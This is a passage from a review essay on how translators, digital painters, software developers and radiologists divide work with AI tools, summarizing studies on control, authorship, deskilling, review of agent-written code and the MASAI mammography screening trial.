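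None of the three tried the reverse order either, in which the translator writes her own version and then looks at the machine's. Guerberof-Arenas and Toral mention this as an open question. It seems the most useful one to test next, since the translator would write the first draft without the machine's speed but still get a second opinion.

### Who decides that there will be a draft

Working translators often can't choose whether to start from a machine translation, because an agency or client may have made one before they see the text. *Toward human-centered AI-assisted terminology work* (San Martín, 2025) summarizes a survey of 50 translators in the United States, conducted in 2024 by the translation scholar Miguel Jiménez-Crespo. The respondents reported a high degree of control over their current tools but expected to have less as AI entered more of their work. They blamed this more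 on the agencies and clients who impose the tools than on AI itself.

Asked what autonomy would mean in future, some survey respondents said it meant turning down jobs that required tools they disliked. Others wanted to switch AI suggestions on and off as they worked, or to have the final say over every sentence. Several objected to locked segments, which are pre-translated passages that the translator cannot edit. Locking a segment takes away the translator's decision right as well as the initiative, even though, as San Martín notes, translators bear ultimate responsibility for the final product.

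The respondents were volunteers predicting that they would lose control, so the survey doesn't establish that control has fallen. It does suggest that a better translation tool would not remove their main worry. Freelancers with plenty of clients can refuse a job, but the others would need protection in a contract or law.

When translators do have a choice, many use AI for something other than a first draft. Chechelnitsky, Gururaja and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 professional translators in January and February 2026 for *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI*. Those who used language models mostly used them to search for vocabulary or cultural background. One translator of Sanskrit and other older Indian languages found the models more accurate than dictionaries. Few translators had the models translate whole texts, and some limited them to short fragments because they felt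 they had less control over longer ones.

Several of the translators read the whole text before translating it, to learn its terms, tone and feel. Post-editing can keep this preparation from shaping the final translation. The paper compares a translator who fixes machine output to a garment worker who sews one seam instead of making the garment.

How much expressiveness a translator loses by starting from a machine draft depends on the text. A literary translator in the study didn't want Tolstoy to sound like Dickens. A legal translator wanted the same term every time and was happy to reuse old documents. A translator of app interfaces already had to avoid words that the agency had banned as unsuited to the brand. Legal and interface translators lose less because their clients already gave them less room for expression.

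The legal translator still wouldn't recommend AI to beginners, who haven't yet learned how to convey a message in another language, and compared AI to a pot on the stove that you can't turn your back on. This is a concern about deskilling, since a beginner who only corrects drafts may never learn to produce the alternatives that Dorst's graduates found so hard to think of. Chechelnitsky and colleagues also found that translators differed greatly in bargaining power. Two with long careers could refuse work that fell below their standards, while an in-house translator felt pressure from an employer to use AI and work faster. The sample leaned toward people in or near universities, so it may overrepresent translators who think of their work as a craft.

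### Seven agents and one translator

Better software could give translators more control when they revise machine drafts. For *CHORUS*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) first interviewed six professional translators about the chatbots they used. A common complaint was that chatbots rewrite a whole sentence at once. One translator couldn't tell whether a rewrite had fixed the terminology or only changed the style, so they had to check everything again.

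The CHORUS system divides revision by type of problem. The translator sees the source sentence and an editable machine draft. Seven AI agents check the draft, one each for accuracy, terminology, fluency, style, suitability for the audience, local conventions and formatting. Each agent proposes changes, and the software moves the agents that seem most relevant to the top of the list. The translator can accept a suggestion, ignore it, ask for another or type her own version. After every edit, the software updates the suggestions to match the new text.

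CHORUS also records keystrokes, pauses and repeated changes to estimate which corrections took the most effort. It then gives the agents the top five as examples. A translator who has struggled over a term in one sentence shouldn't have to explain her choice again in the next.

With Atwood's handbook, the accuracy agent might flag that "economico" misses the shoddiness, and the style agent that the sneer is gone. The translator would still have to see that one insult at the end could solve both problems. The agents help with every kind of checking, but she still has to judge the sentence as a whole.

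Thirty licensed English–Chinese translators revised sentences with CHORUS and with an ordinary chatbot. With CHORUS, they were 33.8% faster, reported a lower workload and produced translations that scored slightly higher on automatic measures of quality. Wang and colleagues rightly attribute these gains to the system as a whole, since CHORUS has a purpose-built interface as well as seven agents.

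In both conditions, however, the translators started from a draft by the same model, GPT-5.3. The experiment therefore compares two ways of post-editing and provides no evidence that either is better than translating from scratch. The software also may not learn the translator's own style, because it learns only from how she edits machine drafts, and she may accept wording she would not have written herself.

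### Five years with Chinese digital painters

A picture is easier to divide than a sentence. A painter can leave the background to AI and paint the face, so painters have been able to set boundaries that post-editors can't. In *Where Does the Human End?*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied where a group of Chinese digital painters set these boundaries.

The researchers recruited 17 people in 2021 and interviewed them once a year until 2025, asking the same questions each time. Eleven were professionals at game studios, publishers or design firms, and six were hobbyists. Fourteen were still taking part in the final year. The yearly interviews recorded participants' opinions at the time, which matters because people's memories of their old opinions tend to drift toward their present ones.

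In 2021, AI meant style filters, avatar generators and retouching features, and one painter called it a toy. By 2022, AI images were all over social media and the mood had turned hostile. At this stage the painters were defending observation, originality, ownership and the meaning of a signature, rather than particular tasks. One said their forests came from somewhere they had been, while AI calculated what a forest statistically looks like. Another used to think their name guaranteed originality and wondered what it meant if viewers couldn't tell the difference. Others objected that companies could train AI on their drawings without asking.

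Between 2022 and 2024, several painters began using AI to find references, choose colors, paint backgrounds, make rough sketches and prepare drafts to show clients. They still made the final selections and corrections, did not delegate their signature style, and took responsibility for what they delivered. They often used AI reluctantly, to meet deadlines. One painter felt cornered in 2022, when colleagues kept posting AI drafts in the group chat. By 2024, the painter reported having no choice, because AI could finish in a minute what took them ten days. Hobbyists, who had no clients to satisfy, could stay selective about using AI for longer.

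By 2025 some of the painters had worked out explicit rules. One hobbyist always sketches by hand, lets AI lay down the base colors, fixes whatever looks wrong and then does the final pass and all the details, calling this "the only way I feel like the drawing is still mine." A professional uses AI for backgrounds, color references and sometimes rough layout, but never lets it design a character's face, which would feel like approving someone else's work. Two others planned to limit AI to early ideas.

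These rules conflict. The hobbyist most wants to keep AI out of the sketch, while the two painters who restrict AI to early ideas allow it at that stage. Like Barak-Medina's proposal for screenwriters, the painters' rules keep the creative core for the person, but the painters disagree about which part of the picture that is, so no single ranking of steps would suit them all. The hobbyist, who always got stuck on coloring, may also never get better at it if AI does that step.

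The professionals decided where AI's part in the work ended, but this did not give them control over what happened to the time they saved. One illustrator had been considered fast at one concept drawing a week, and with AI could produce three or four a day. The pay stayed about the same, and clients asked for more revisions because the work came faster. Five of the 14 painters interviewed in 2025 reported lower salaries, fewer opportunities or unemployment. A student who had called AI images "visual gibberish" in 2022 now considered composition, color, line and character design and wasn't sure what they still had to offer.

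The painters' accounts aren't enough to separate the effect of AI on pay from other changes in the Chinese games and illustration business, and 14 people are too few to show how common each outcome is. The study's strength is that Meng and colleagues went back to the same people. A survey in 2022 would have found painters rejecting AI, and one in 2024 would have found many of them using it and apparently reconciled to it. But their views on training data, credit and authorship changed much less than their working habits, so using a tool every day is weak evidence that a painter has stopped objecting to it.

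### Steering a picture before it exists

The Chinese painters kept their authorship by doing certain steps themselves. Wang and Pushkarna instead tried to preserve people's agency by letting them correct the AI's interpretation before it generates anything.

In their system, a user might ask for a picture of a cat hosting a party. The software displays a diagram of its interpretation of the request, with solid borders around things the user mentioned and dashed borders around additions such as a patio. It asks multiple-choice questions about whatever is unclear and lists settings such as lighting and camera angle. The user can change any of this, or click "You Decide" to leave a question to the AI. The system produces the picture only after these steps. It can also make stories and videos the same way.

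Eight people used it for half an hour and rated its effect on the feeling from 1 (diminished) to 5 (strengthened), with 3 meaning no difference.

| Feeling | Average rating | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sense of agency | 4.09 | 0.84 |
| Control | 3.89 | 0.69 |
| Ownership | 3.22 | 1.49 |
| Authorship | 2.75 | 1.13 |

The average rating of 2.75 out of 5 means that people's sense of authorship was slightly lower than before, since 3 on this scale means no change. Only seven people rated it, so the difference from 3 could easily be chance. One participant explained that authorship didn't change "because I am still the author regardless". Someone with that view would naturally answer 3, however strongly they felt it. Part of the gap between agency and authorship may come from this, because a tool can make people feel more in control than usual but can't do much to raise the sense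 of authorship of someone who already claims all of it.

The ownership ratings obscure a split between the half of participants who felt strong ownership and the half who felt little or none. In the second group, one participant objected to the training data after a recognizable logo appeared in a picture. Another had been exploring without an idea of their own and thought they would have felt more ownership if they had started with one. A third had picked from the AI's options at every step and by the end no longer knew whether the result was what they had wanted. The questions were supposed to stop a finished picture from steering the user, but the options steered this participant instead. Kong raised the same problem about choosing among arguments that someone else has proposed.

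All eight participants came from the researchers' own institution. Five worked in AI research and engineering, two were interaction designers and one was a user researcher. They compared the system with their usual tools from memory, and there was no control group. Professional painters might well react differently, particularly to the system's reliance on words. One participant found it easy to specify how the things in a picture related to each other but hard to convey a style they had in mind. Another could decide what would be in the picture but felt they were leaving most of the styling to the AI, because they couldn't submit their own work as a model.

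## Software developers and coding agents

People can run a program to see whether it works, which they can't do with a translation or a painting. A developer can therefore accept machine-written code without reading it if it passes her tests. She also usually decides what she wants before the machine produces anything, whereas a post-editor gets the draft first. So developers tend to keep the initiative that translators lose, but they may know much less about the finished work.

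Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, define a coding agent as a large language model combined with a general-purpose "harness", software that lets the model search a project's files, edit them and run commands. After each command, the model receives the result, such as an error message, and picks the next step. An agent can go through many rounds before a person sees anything, while a chatbot only supplies code for the developer to paste in and try. Coding agents became mainstream after the AI company Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and they became much more reliable that November.

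### One feature, from request to release

Suppose the staff of an online shop want a button that downloads the month's orders as a spreadsheet. The developer first writes a specification covering the columns in the file, how it shows refunds and who may download it. For the design, the agent traces how the shop stores its orders and suggests two ways to build the feature. She chooses one, and the agent proposes how to split the work into pieces small enough to review. It then writes the code, runs it, reads the errors and tries again until the tests pass. A second agent might look for mistakes before the developer reviews the change herself and decides whether to release it.

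In their 2026 survey, Ververs and colleagues asked developers to say who should do each of 19 subtasks like these. The table shows how developers who used coding agents answered for the subtasks closest to the spreadsheet feature.

| Step | Subtask | Mainly the person | About equally | Mainly the agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | Decide what the result must achieve | 83% | 9% | 8% |
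| Design | Develop and criticize the plan | 54% | 31% | 15% |
| Design | Split the work into reviewable pieces | 27% | 30% | 43% |
| Coding | Write the code and run automatic checks | 15% | 19% | 66% |
| Testing | Decide what counts as evidence that it works | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| Review | Look for gaps, risks and problems | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| Release | Judge that the change is ready | 86% | 8% | 6% |

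Most developers wanted to keep the specification, the standard of evidence and the release, and to give the coding to the agent. They were evenly divided about review, which determines whether coding is augmented or automated. Coding is augmented if the developer reads what the agent wrote, and automated if she only looks at the test results.

The survey asked who *should* do each subtask, so the answers describe an ideal, which may differ from what developers do in practice.

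### How the split moved in a year

Before running the survey, Ververs and colleagues studied what four early adopters of coding agents wrote about their work in 2025. Mitchell Hashimoto, Armin Ronacher, Peter Steinberger and Simon Willison were all respected programmers before agents existed. Their blog posts and one recorded coding session showed three kinds of work that they kept largely for themselves:

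- **Forming intent.** They set the purpose, the constraints and the criteria for success, and chose the architecture, meaning the overall structure of the system. Agents could suggest alternatives but had no authority to decide.
- **Turning intent into a design.** They chose what information the agent would see, wrote its instructions, set up a safe environment for it to work in and broke the work into pieces.
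- **Evaluating the result.** They decided how closely to review each change and whether to accept, modify or discard it.

Agents may have done most of the work by volume, but only in a supporting role. All four men considered themselves fully accountable for the result.

The researchers then used these writings to predict how developers would answer the survey, which ran from August 4 to September 15, 2026. Of the 413 people who answered at least one question, 242 gave usable responses. This group consisted of 171 users of coding agents, 69 non-users and two people whose answers were too incomplete to classify. The users' answers confirmed 11 of the 15 predictions, contradicted two and were inconclusive on the other two.

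Both contradicted predictions concerned turning intent into a design. The early adopters had decided which information mattered for a task and split up the work themselves, while the 2026 users treated both as shared subtasks. Ververs and colleagues attribute this change to agents having become better at planning and at automatically selecting relevant information. So agents now seem to help prepare the work, while people still set the goals and approve the result.

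This is weak evidence about how any one developer's habits changed, because it compares four prominent writers with a different group of volunteers, most of them in Germany. The gap between users and non-users of agents is more striking, with 15% of users and 59% of non-users thinking that writing and checking code should be mainly a person's job. Some non-users may have avoided agents because they already held this view.

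Nearly everyone in both groups agreed that developers must answer for an agent's mistakes. Yet 36% of users said that for many tasks they trusted their AI tools more than themselves, and 58% worried about relying on the tools too much. Heavier users trusted the tools more but were no less worried about overreliance.

### What developers want from the collaboration

The survey also asked people to describe how they would like to work with an agent. Ververs and colleagues found three notions of collaboration in the 154 replies.

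Most people decided how to divide work with the agent one activity at a time. They would hand over work that was clear and easy to check, and work jointly with the agent on unfamiliar code, for example by asking it questions about a prototype until they understood the code. In a separate question, 78% of users preferred joint work for an unfamiliar task with subtle requirements, compared with 34% for a familiar task.

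Others used "collaboration" to mean the whole development process, including the parts the agent did alone. One respondent planned with the agent, let it run, reviewed and tested the outcome, and then repeated the process. Two colleagues could therefore both say they collaborate with an agent, even if one follows every step and the other sees only the beginning and the end.

The third notion was personal preference with no engineering reason behind it. One person liked being a developer, thought of software as a craft and wondered what value they would have if they only defined tasks. Another had been coding for almost 30 years and never wanted to write another line. Such preferences appeared in only 14 of the 154 replies, but that is a poor measure of how many developers have them, because the question was when people would want each way of working and why, which invites practical reasons.

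These feelings seemed to matter more when researchers asked about them directly. For *AI Where It Matters*, Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues (2025) invited 8,000 Microsoft developers to take a survey in July 2025 and analyzed 860 responses. Developers rated tasks on their value, how well they fit the developer's professional identity, how accountable the developer felt for them and how demanding they were. They also rated how open they were to AI support for each task and how often they used it.

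Developers were slightly less open to AI support for tasks they identified with, but used AI slightly more for them. A one-standard-deviation increase in identification was associated with 0.09 standard deviations lower openness and 0.15 higher use. Choudhuri and colleagues conclude that people protect the work that defines them while using AI to extend their skills. Of those who rated coding, 97% identified with it, compared with 31% for documentation. One developer didn't want AI to write code because that was the part they enjoyed.

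Developers used AI more on tasks where they felt more accountable (a rise of 0.18 standard deviations). They treated it as an extra safeguard and insisted on making the decision themselves. One said of code review, "my approval puts my name on it". All of these associations are small, and a survey can't show that identity or accountability caused them. The survey also predates the more reliable agents of late 2025.

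### Juniors and seniors in unfamiliar code

A developer's control over an agent depends partly on how well she knows the code. Feng and colleagues' study of junior and senior engineers shows this more clearly than the surveys, because the researchers also gave people a task. First, five senior engineers described problems that require experience and rated which would best reveal it. Ten juniors, none with more than a year of full-time work, then had 30 minutes to try to fix three hidden bugs in a web application with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Five other seniors reviewed the juniors' code and prompts.

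In interviews, both juniors and seniors said that when they knew the code well, they gave the agent small jobs and rejected changes too large to review. One junior did the same during the test, stopping the agent when it "started spiraling" over what turned out to be a three-line fix.

Senior and junior developers differed more in unfamiliar code. Seniors asked the agent to show how the code worked or to compare designs, but made the design decisions themselves. Juniors had less experience to guide the agent with. Some let it take over, which one compared to free fall, while others refused its larger changes or avoided it. One junior said they trusted Cursor more than themselves in such code until colleagues had reviewed the work.

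Five of the ten juniors fixed all three bugs, and only one fixed none. But half the group rated their understanding of the code at 2 out of 5. Their average confidence in coding without AI fell from 3.9 to 3.3 out of 5 over the session. The study had no comparison group without an agent, so working on a difficult, unfamiliar program for half an hour may be enough to explain the fall.

Several junior developers felt uneasy about submitting AI-written code they didn't understand. One said, "It has my name on it, but I have no idea why it works." Two others still felt accomplished when they had taken part in the design.

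Feng and colleagues propose "prompt-and-code reviews", in which a junior explains the main prompts behind a change and a senior reviews them along with the code. This would show whether the junior had reasoned about the problem or had kept asking until the tests passed. It would also give seniors more to read, and one senior already warned that agents produce so much code that reviewers get exhausted and miss mistakes. A later paper by Yun, Taranova and colleagues, *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026), leaves open whether such reviews would sustain learning or become bureaucracy.

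### Anthropic's engineers on delegation and craft

For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. They reported using Claude, the company's AI, in 59% of their work on average, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work to it. Developers at an AI company might be expected to delegate more than other developers, because they get new tools early and have experts nearby.

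That figure is imprecise. The lowest band in Anthropic's questionnaire, the *Claude at Work Survey*, is 0–20%, so the group includes anyone who could delegate nothing. Respondents also differed on whether "fully" allowed for a light check. In 2026, The Decoder reported on another Anthropic survey, in which half of Claude users said that AI could already handle half their work. Those respondents were not Anthropic's engineers, and work that AI can handle may still need checking.

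Anthropic also analyzed 200,000 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from February and August 2025. Between those months, the agent's longest run of actions without human input in a session rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, and the number of messages from the person fell from 6.2 to 4.1. The engineers were stepping in less often, though they still described close supervision.

The developers disagreed about how coding agents affected their craft. One had been programming for 25 years and drew much of their professional satisfaction from being good at it. They called the change the end of an era. Another had believed they enjoyed writing code, but found they only enjoyed what it let them do.

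Opinions about skill were just as divided. Many engineers could now work outside their specialty. One back-end engineer, for example, built a complex user interface with Claude. Others missed the incidental learning that comes from solving a problem by hand. An engineer hunting for a bug learns how the system fits together by reading irrelevant code, which Claude skips by going straight to the bug. Anthropic calls this a "paradox of supervision", because people need coding skills to supervise Claude and may lose them by using it. Some engineers occasionally worked without Claude to stay sharp. One was certain their skills were declining but thought they no longer needed them.

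The survey wasn't anonymous, and the respondents worked for the company that makes the tool, so they had reasons to praise it, which makes their complaints more credible. But people are poor judges of whether they are losing a skill, so the complaints don't establish that anyone has lost one.

### The programming library experiment

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how AI affects learning a new skill. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write a full solution to either task. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

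The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the experiment. The gap was widest on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to resolve them on their own. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

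From screen recordings, the researchers identified six ways of using the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
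| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had the assistant repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

People who used the assistant to understand the code scored about as well as those who had no AI, or better. The seven who asked only about concepts scored 65% and took only a few minutes longer than those who delegated everything. The lowest scores came from people who wrote some code themselves but had the assistant fix it. They did more of the coding than those who delegated everything, but missed the practice that teaches debugging.

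The experiment randomized only access to AI, though. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that people chose how to use the assistant, so the better learners may have asked for explanations because they were more curious or more able. Each group also had only two to seven people, so one strong programmer could shift its average substantially. The experiment therefore shows that access to the assistant reduced learning, but only suggests that asking for explanations would have prevented the loss.

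An experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, described in the same paper, fits this suggestion. Access to AI raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were concentrated among people who had the assistant explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. The two experiments' opposite overall results may partly reflect how many people in each used AI in each way. In this experiment too, however, people chose for themselves how to use the AI.

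*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) similarly distinguishes AI that replaces practice from AI that complements it. The study followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. A practice style linked to AI use was associated with slower skill growth among ordinary users, but not among those who had qualified for elite contests. This difference may arise because the contests select people who have kept learning, so the finding doesn't show that elite programmers can safely let AI do their practice.

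Shen and Tamkin tested a chat assistant, but they expect the loss to be larger with agents. Someone using a chatbot has to work out what to ask, and several participants reread the instructions and rewrote their questions before sending them. Someone using an agent has to do much less of this.

### Owning code that nobody has read

As agents write more code, developers read a smaller share of it. The four early adopters agreed that they were responsible for all of the code but disagreed about what this required. Ronacher held that the developer is responsible regardless of who wrote the code, and he did not use AI for work where its output would never be good enough to approve. Willison held that developers must deliver code they have proved to work, and Hashimoto that a human must make the final judgment before release. Steinberger managed the architecture and checked only selected parts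 of the code, an approach that most clearly of the four allows a developer to own a system while leaving much of its code unread.

There is a good case for this. Programmers already rely on code they never read, such as the machine instructions a compiler produces from their programs. Several of Anthropic's engineers compared agents to earlier languages that took over tasks such as managing memory, which most programmers were happy to give up. Steinberger thinks the hardest parts of the work are designing the system, structuring the database and choosing which outside software to build on. A developer who makes these decisions has shaped the product more than one who typed the code for someone else's plan. The sense of accomplishment that the two juniors felt after taking part in the design suggests that the feeling of ownership can also move from code to design.

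The objection is that nobody can answer for what they don't understand. One of the Microsoft developers warned that handing over the thinking can lead to errors "that eventually no one understands". The comparison with compilers is also imperfect. A compiler follows fixed rules, so the programmer's own text determines what the program will do, whereas a specification in English leaves many choices to the agent. In the online shop, the developer may have specified who can download the spreadsheet but not whether a download link still works after an employee leaves. If the agent creates permanent links and no test covers the case, former employees can see customers' orders without anyone having decided to allow it.

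Part of the disagreement arises because "answer for" can mean either accepting blame for code or being able to explain and repair it. A developer can accept blame for code she has never read, just as the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* were answerable for cases they had never checked. The near-unanimous survey answers on accountability establish only this first kind of responsibility. A developer needs to understand the code to explain its behavior or repair it in an emergency, and she can't give reasons for choices she doesn't know were made.

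She doesn't need to read every line to meet this standard. She can question the agent about its choices, as many of the survey respondents did, and check its answers against the important parts of the code. How much she should read depends on whether she would notice a failure and could undo it. If a column in the spreadsheet is wrong, the accountant will probably notice and the developer can fix it the same day. She should read all the code that controls access to customers' data, because a leak may go unnoticed and she can't take the data back. Tests are a good substitute for reading only if they aren't based on the same misunderstanding as the code, and they may well be if the agent wrote both.

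Checking selected parts works only if the developer knows which parts to select. One of Anthropic's security engineers described a solution from Claude that was clever in a dangerous way, which only someone with experience would have recognized. Steinberger and the other early adopters gained their experience by writing and debugging code for years. Shen and Tamkin found the largest loss in debugging, so developers who start out with agents may find it harder to learn where to look. None of these studies measured how often developers catch serious faults in code they leave unread, and that evidence would do the most to settle the dispute.

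Owning software at the level of design also requires developers to keep designing it. Planning and design rose from 1% of Claude Code use at Anthropic in February 2025 to 10% six months later, and the users surveyed in 2026 already shared decisions about how to split up the work with their agents. A developer who accepts an agent's architecture and then adjusts it may, like a post-editor of machine translation, no longer be able to think of the system she would have designed herself.

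## Reading medical images: which cases and which steps go to the AI

Developers can choose which parts of an agent's code to read closely. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and scans, also have more to read than they have time for, and some breast screening programs now let an AI decide which images get the most attention. The results are easier to check than those of coding or translation, because doctors usually learn eventually whether a patient had cancer. Most imaging studies therefore measure accuracy, so they are better evidence about doctors' control over results than about whether doctors feel a diagnosis is their own.

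### Four ways to share an X-ray

Suppose a patient with a bad cough has a chest X-ray, and the hospital has an AI that estimates the chance of pneumonia. The hospital could divide the work in at least four ways.

| Division | What happens | What the radiologist does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI reads first | The AI marks a suspicious area before she opens the image | Judges the AI's proposal |
| Radiologist reads first | She records a diagnosis, then sees the AI's estimate | Decides whether to change her mind |
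| Both together | The image and the estimate appear on her screen at once | Forms her view with the AI's already in sight |
| Different cases | The AI clears some X-rays as normal and sends her the rest | Decides only the cases she receives |

Detection is augmented as long as a radiologist decides every case. It is automated for any X-ray that the AI clears alone.

Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, argued for separating the roles in a July 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, a news article from the society that publishes the journal, describes their three models:

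- **AI-first.** The AI does an early step, such as summarizing the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the image.
- **Doctor-first.** The radiologist interprets the image, and the AI drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- **Case allocation.** The AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others, and they share the rest.

"First" here mostly means the order of different steps, whereas in the table it means who looks at the same image first. According to Carey's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework*, Rajpurkar and Topol favor case allocation. They list three versions of it: the AI rules out normal cases, its risk score determines how many people read a case, or the software routes cases by complexity.

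They want separate roles because radiologists who see an AI's answer are prone both to relying on it too much (automation bias) and to giving too little weight to a right answer (automation neglect). Rajpurkar describes radiologists as "afraid to trust AI fully, but too reliant to ignore it."

A hospital that allocates cases between radiologists and AI still has to decide which cases the AI can handle. But it can decide once, using thousands of past cases with known outcomes, instead of leaving a radiologist to decide whether to trust the AI on every image. This seems to be the best argument for the proposal, and Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programs to test it. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* notes that Rajpurkar co-founded a radiology AI company, so he has a financial interest in hospitals giving AI a larger role.

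### Why an accurate AI may not help

Some of the best evidence for separate roles comes from *Combining human expertise with artificial intelligence*, a 2023 paper by Rajpurkar and the economists Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and Tobias Salz. In their experiment, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report covering a talk by Rajpurkar, gives the main results. The AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at ranking sick patients above healthy ones, and its probability estimates were more accurate than those of 90% of them. Yet seeing the predictions didn't make the radiologists more accurate on average.

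The researchers' explanation was automation neglect, which means giving the AI's assessment too little weight. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 20% and the AI puts it at 90%. If the AI is usually more accurate on such images, her final estimate should be much closer to 90% than to 20%. If she only moves to 40%, she may send home a patient who needs treatment.

AI predictions can also do harm when the AI is unsure. If a radiologist is rightly confident that the chance of an abnormality is only 5%, an AI estimate of 50% may push her up to 25%, and she may order a scan that the patient doesn't need. In the experiment, the AI helped most when the radiologist was uncertain and the AI was confident. Uncertain predictions made performance worse, and an average across all cases can hide both effects.

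Even without bias, the two estimates are hard to combine well. The radiologist and the AI looked at the same X-ray, so if both suspect pneumonia because of the same white patch, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent opinions would be. When they disagree, she needs to know whether the AI detected something she missed or misread something she understood, and she can't learn this from a percentage.

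Rajpurkar proposes that the AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, with the AI's opinion available only when the clinicians are unsure. Radiologists would no longer read the cases where their involvement seems to add least.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a study of how people change their beliefs after AI recommendations, also found automation neglect. But radiologists may behave differently at work, where they use the same tool for months and real patients depend on the answer. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. They neither deferred to the AI nor ignored it, and some consistently agreed with it more often than others. When they reported a clot that the AI hadn't detected, later scans supported them more often than when they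 dismissed a clot it had flagged. This suggests that they added more by looking for clots the AI had missed than by overruling its warnings.

### Forming a view before seeing the AI's

A radiologist can protect her judgment by committing to a diagnosis before she looks at the AI's. None of the translation experiments tested this order.

*Who Goes First?* (2022) tested whether it matters when radiologists see an AI's findings. Nineteen veterinary radiologists reviewed two series of 20 X-rays. Eleven saw each X-ray and the AI's findings together, and eight had to record a provisional diagnosis before seeing the findings. Those who recorded a diagnosis first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

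So forming a view first makes people more independent, but not necessarily more accurate. It should help against automation bias, since a radiologist who has already written "no fracture" won't simply adopt the AI's finding of a fracture. But if her main problem is automation neglect, as it was in the chest X-ray experiment, committing first could make it worse. The study's 19 participants are too few to establish how much accuracy a hospital would gain or lose.

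Another way to keep human judgments independent is to hide the AI's result until the radiologists have finished. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The AI could add a case to the discussion but couldn't remove one that a radiologist had flagged. Two radiologists plus the AI did better than two radiologists alone, but this method doesn't reduce the number of mammograms the radiologists have to read.

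### One radiologist or two: the Swedish mammography trial

European breast screening programs usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, tested whether an AI could decide which mammograms need two readers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned about 106,000 women in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or standard double reading.

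Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the rule in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI automated this allocation, since nobody reviewed a score before it took effect. It also augmented detection by marking suspicious areas.

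The designers calibrated the AI to put about a tenth of examinations at each score. With standard double reading, 1,000 examinations require 2,000 readings. If a tenth go to two radiologists and the rest go to one, the total is 900 + (2 × 100) = 1,100 readings, a cut of 45%. The trial reported 61,248 readings compared with 109,692, a cut of 44%.

These figures are close partly by coincidence. Only 7.2% of examinations scored 10, so the cut should have been larger. The totals make sense if they also include consensus meetings, where two radiologists reassess a difficult case.

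| Readings per 1,000 examinations | Double reading | AI-supported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First reading | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Second reading, high-risk cases | 1,000 (all cases) | 72 |
| Second reading, cases the AI failed to score | – | 7 |
| Consensus meetings, at two readings each | 74 | 76 |
| Total | 2,074 | 1,155 |

Counting each meeting as two readings is an inference, but it reproduces the reported totals to within one reading per 1,000. The AI removed about 92% of ordinary second readings and none of the meetings. The saving in hours may be smaller than 44%, because the AI mostly removed second readings of low-risk images, which are probably quicker than discussions of hard cases.

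Radiologists kept real control over whom to recall for further tests. Their instructions were to recall women with the very highest scores unless the AI's finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women. This is much stronger evidence of control than a rule giving doctors the final say, because it shows that they often overruled the AI.

However, the radiologists could see the AI's score as they read. The designers chose this because people tend to overlook things they rarely find. They hoped that a high score would make radiologists more alert and a low one would make them less prone to false alarms. The AI's marks on the image stayed hidden until the end of the reading, so radiologists searched each mammogram for themselves.

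Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) give the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are cancers that doctors diagnose between screenings, after the last screening found nothing. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers among the screened women that screening caught, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it correctly cleared.

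| Result | AI-supported | Double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

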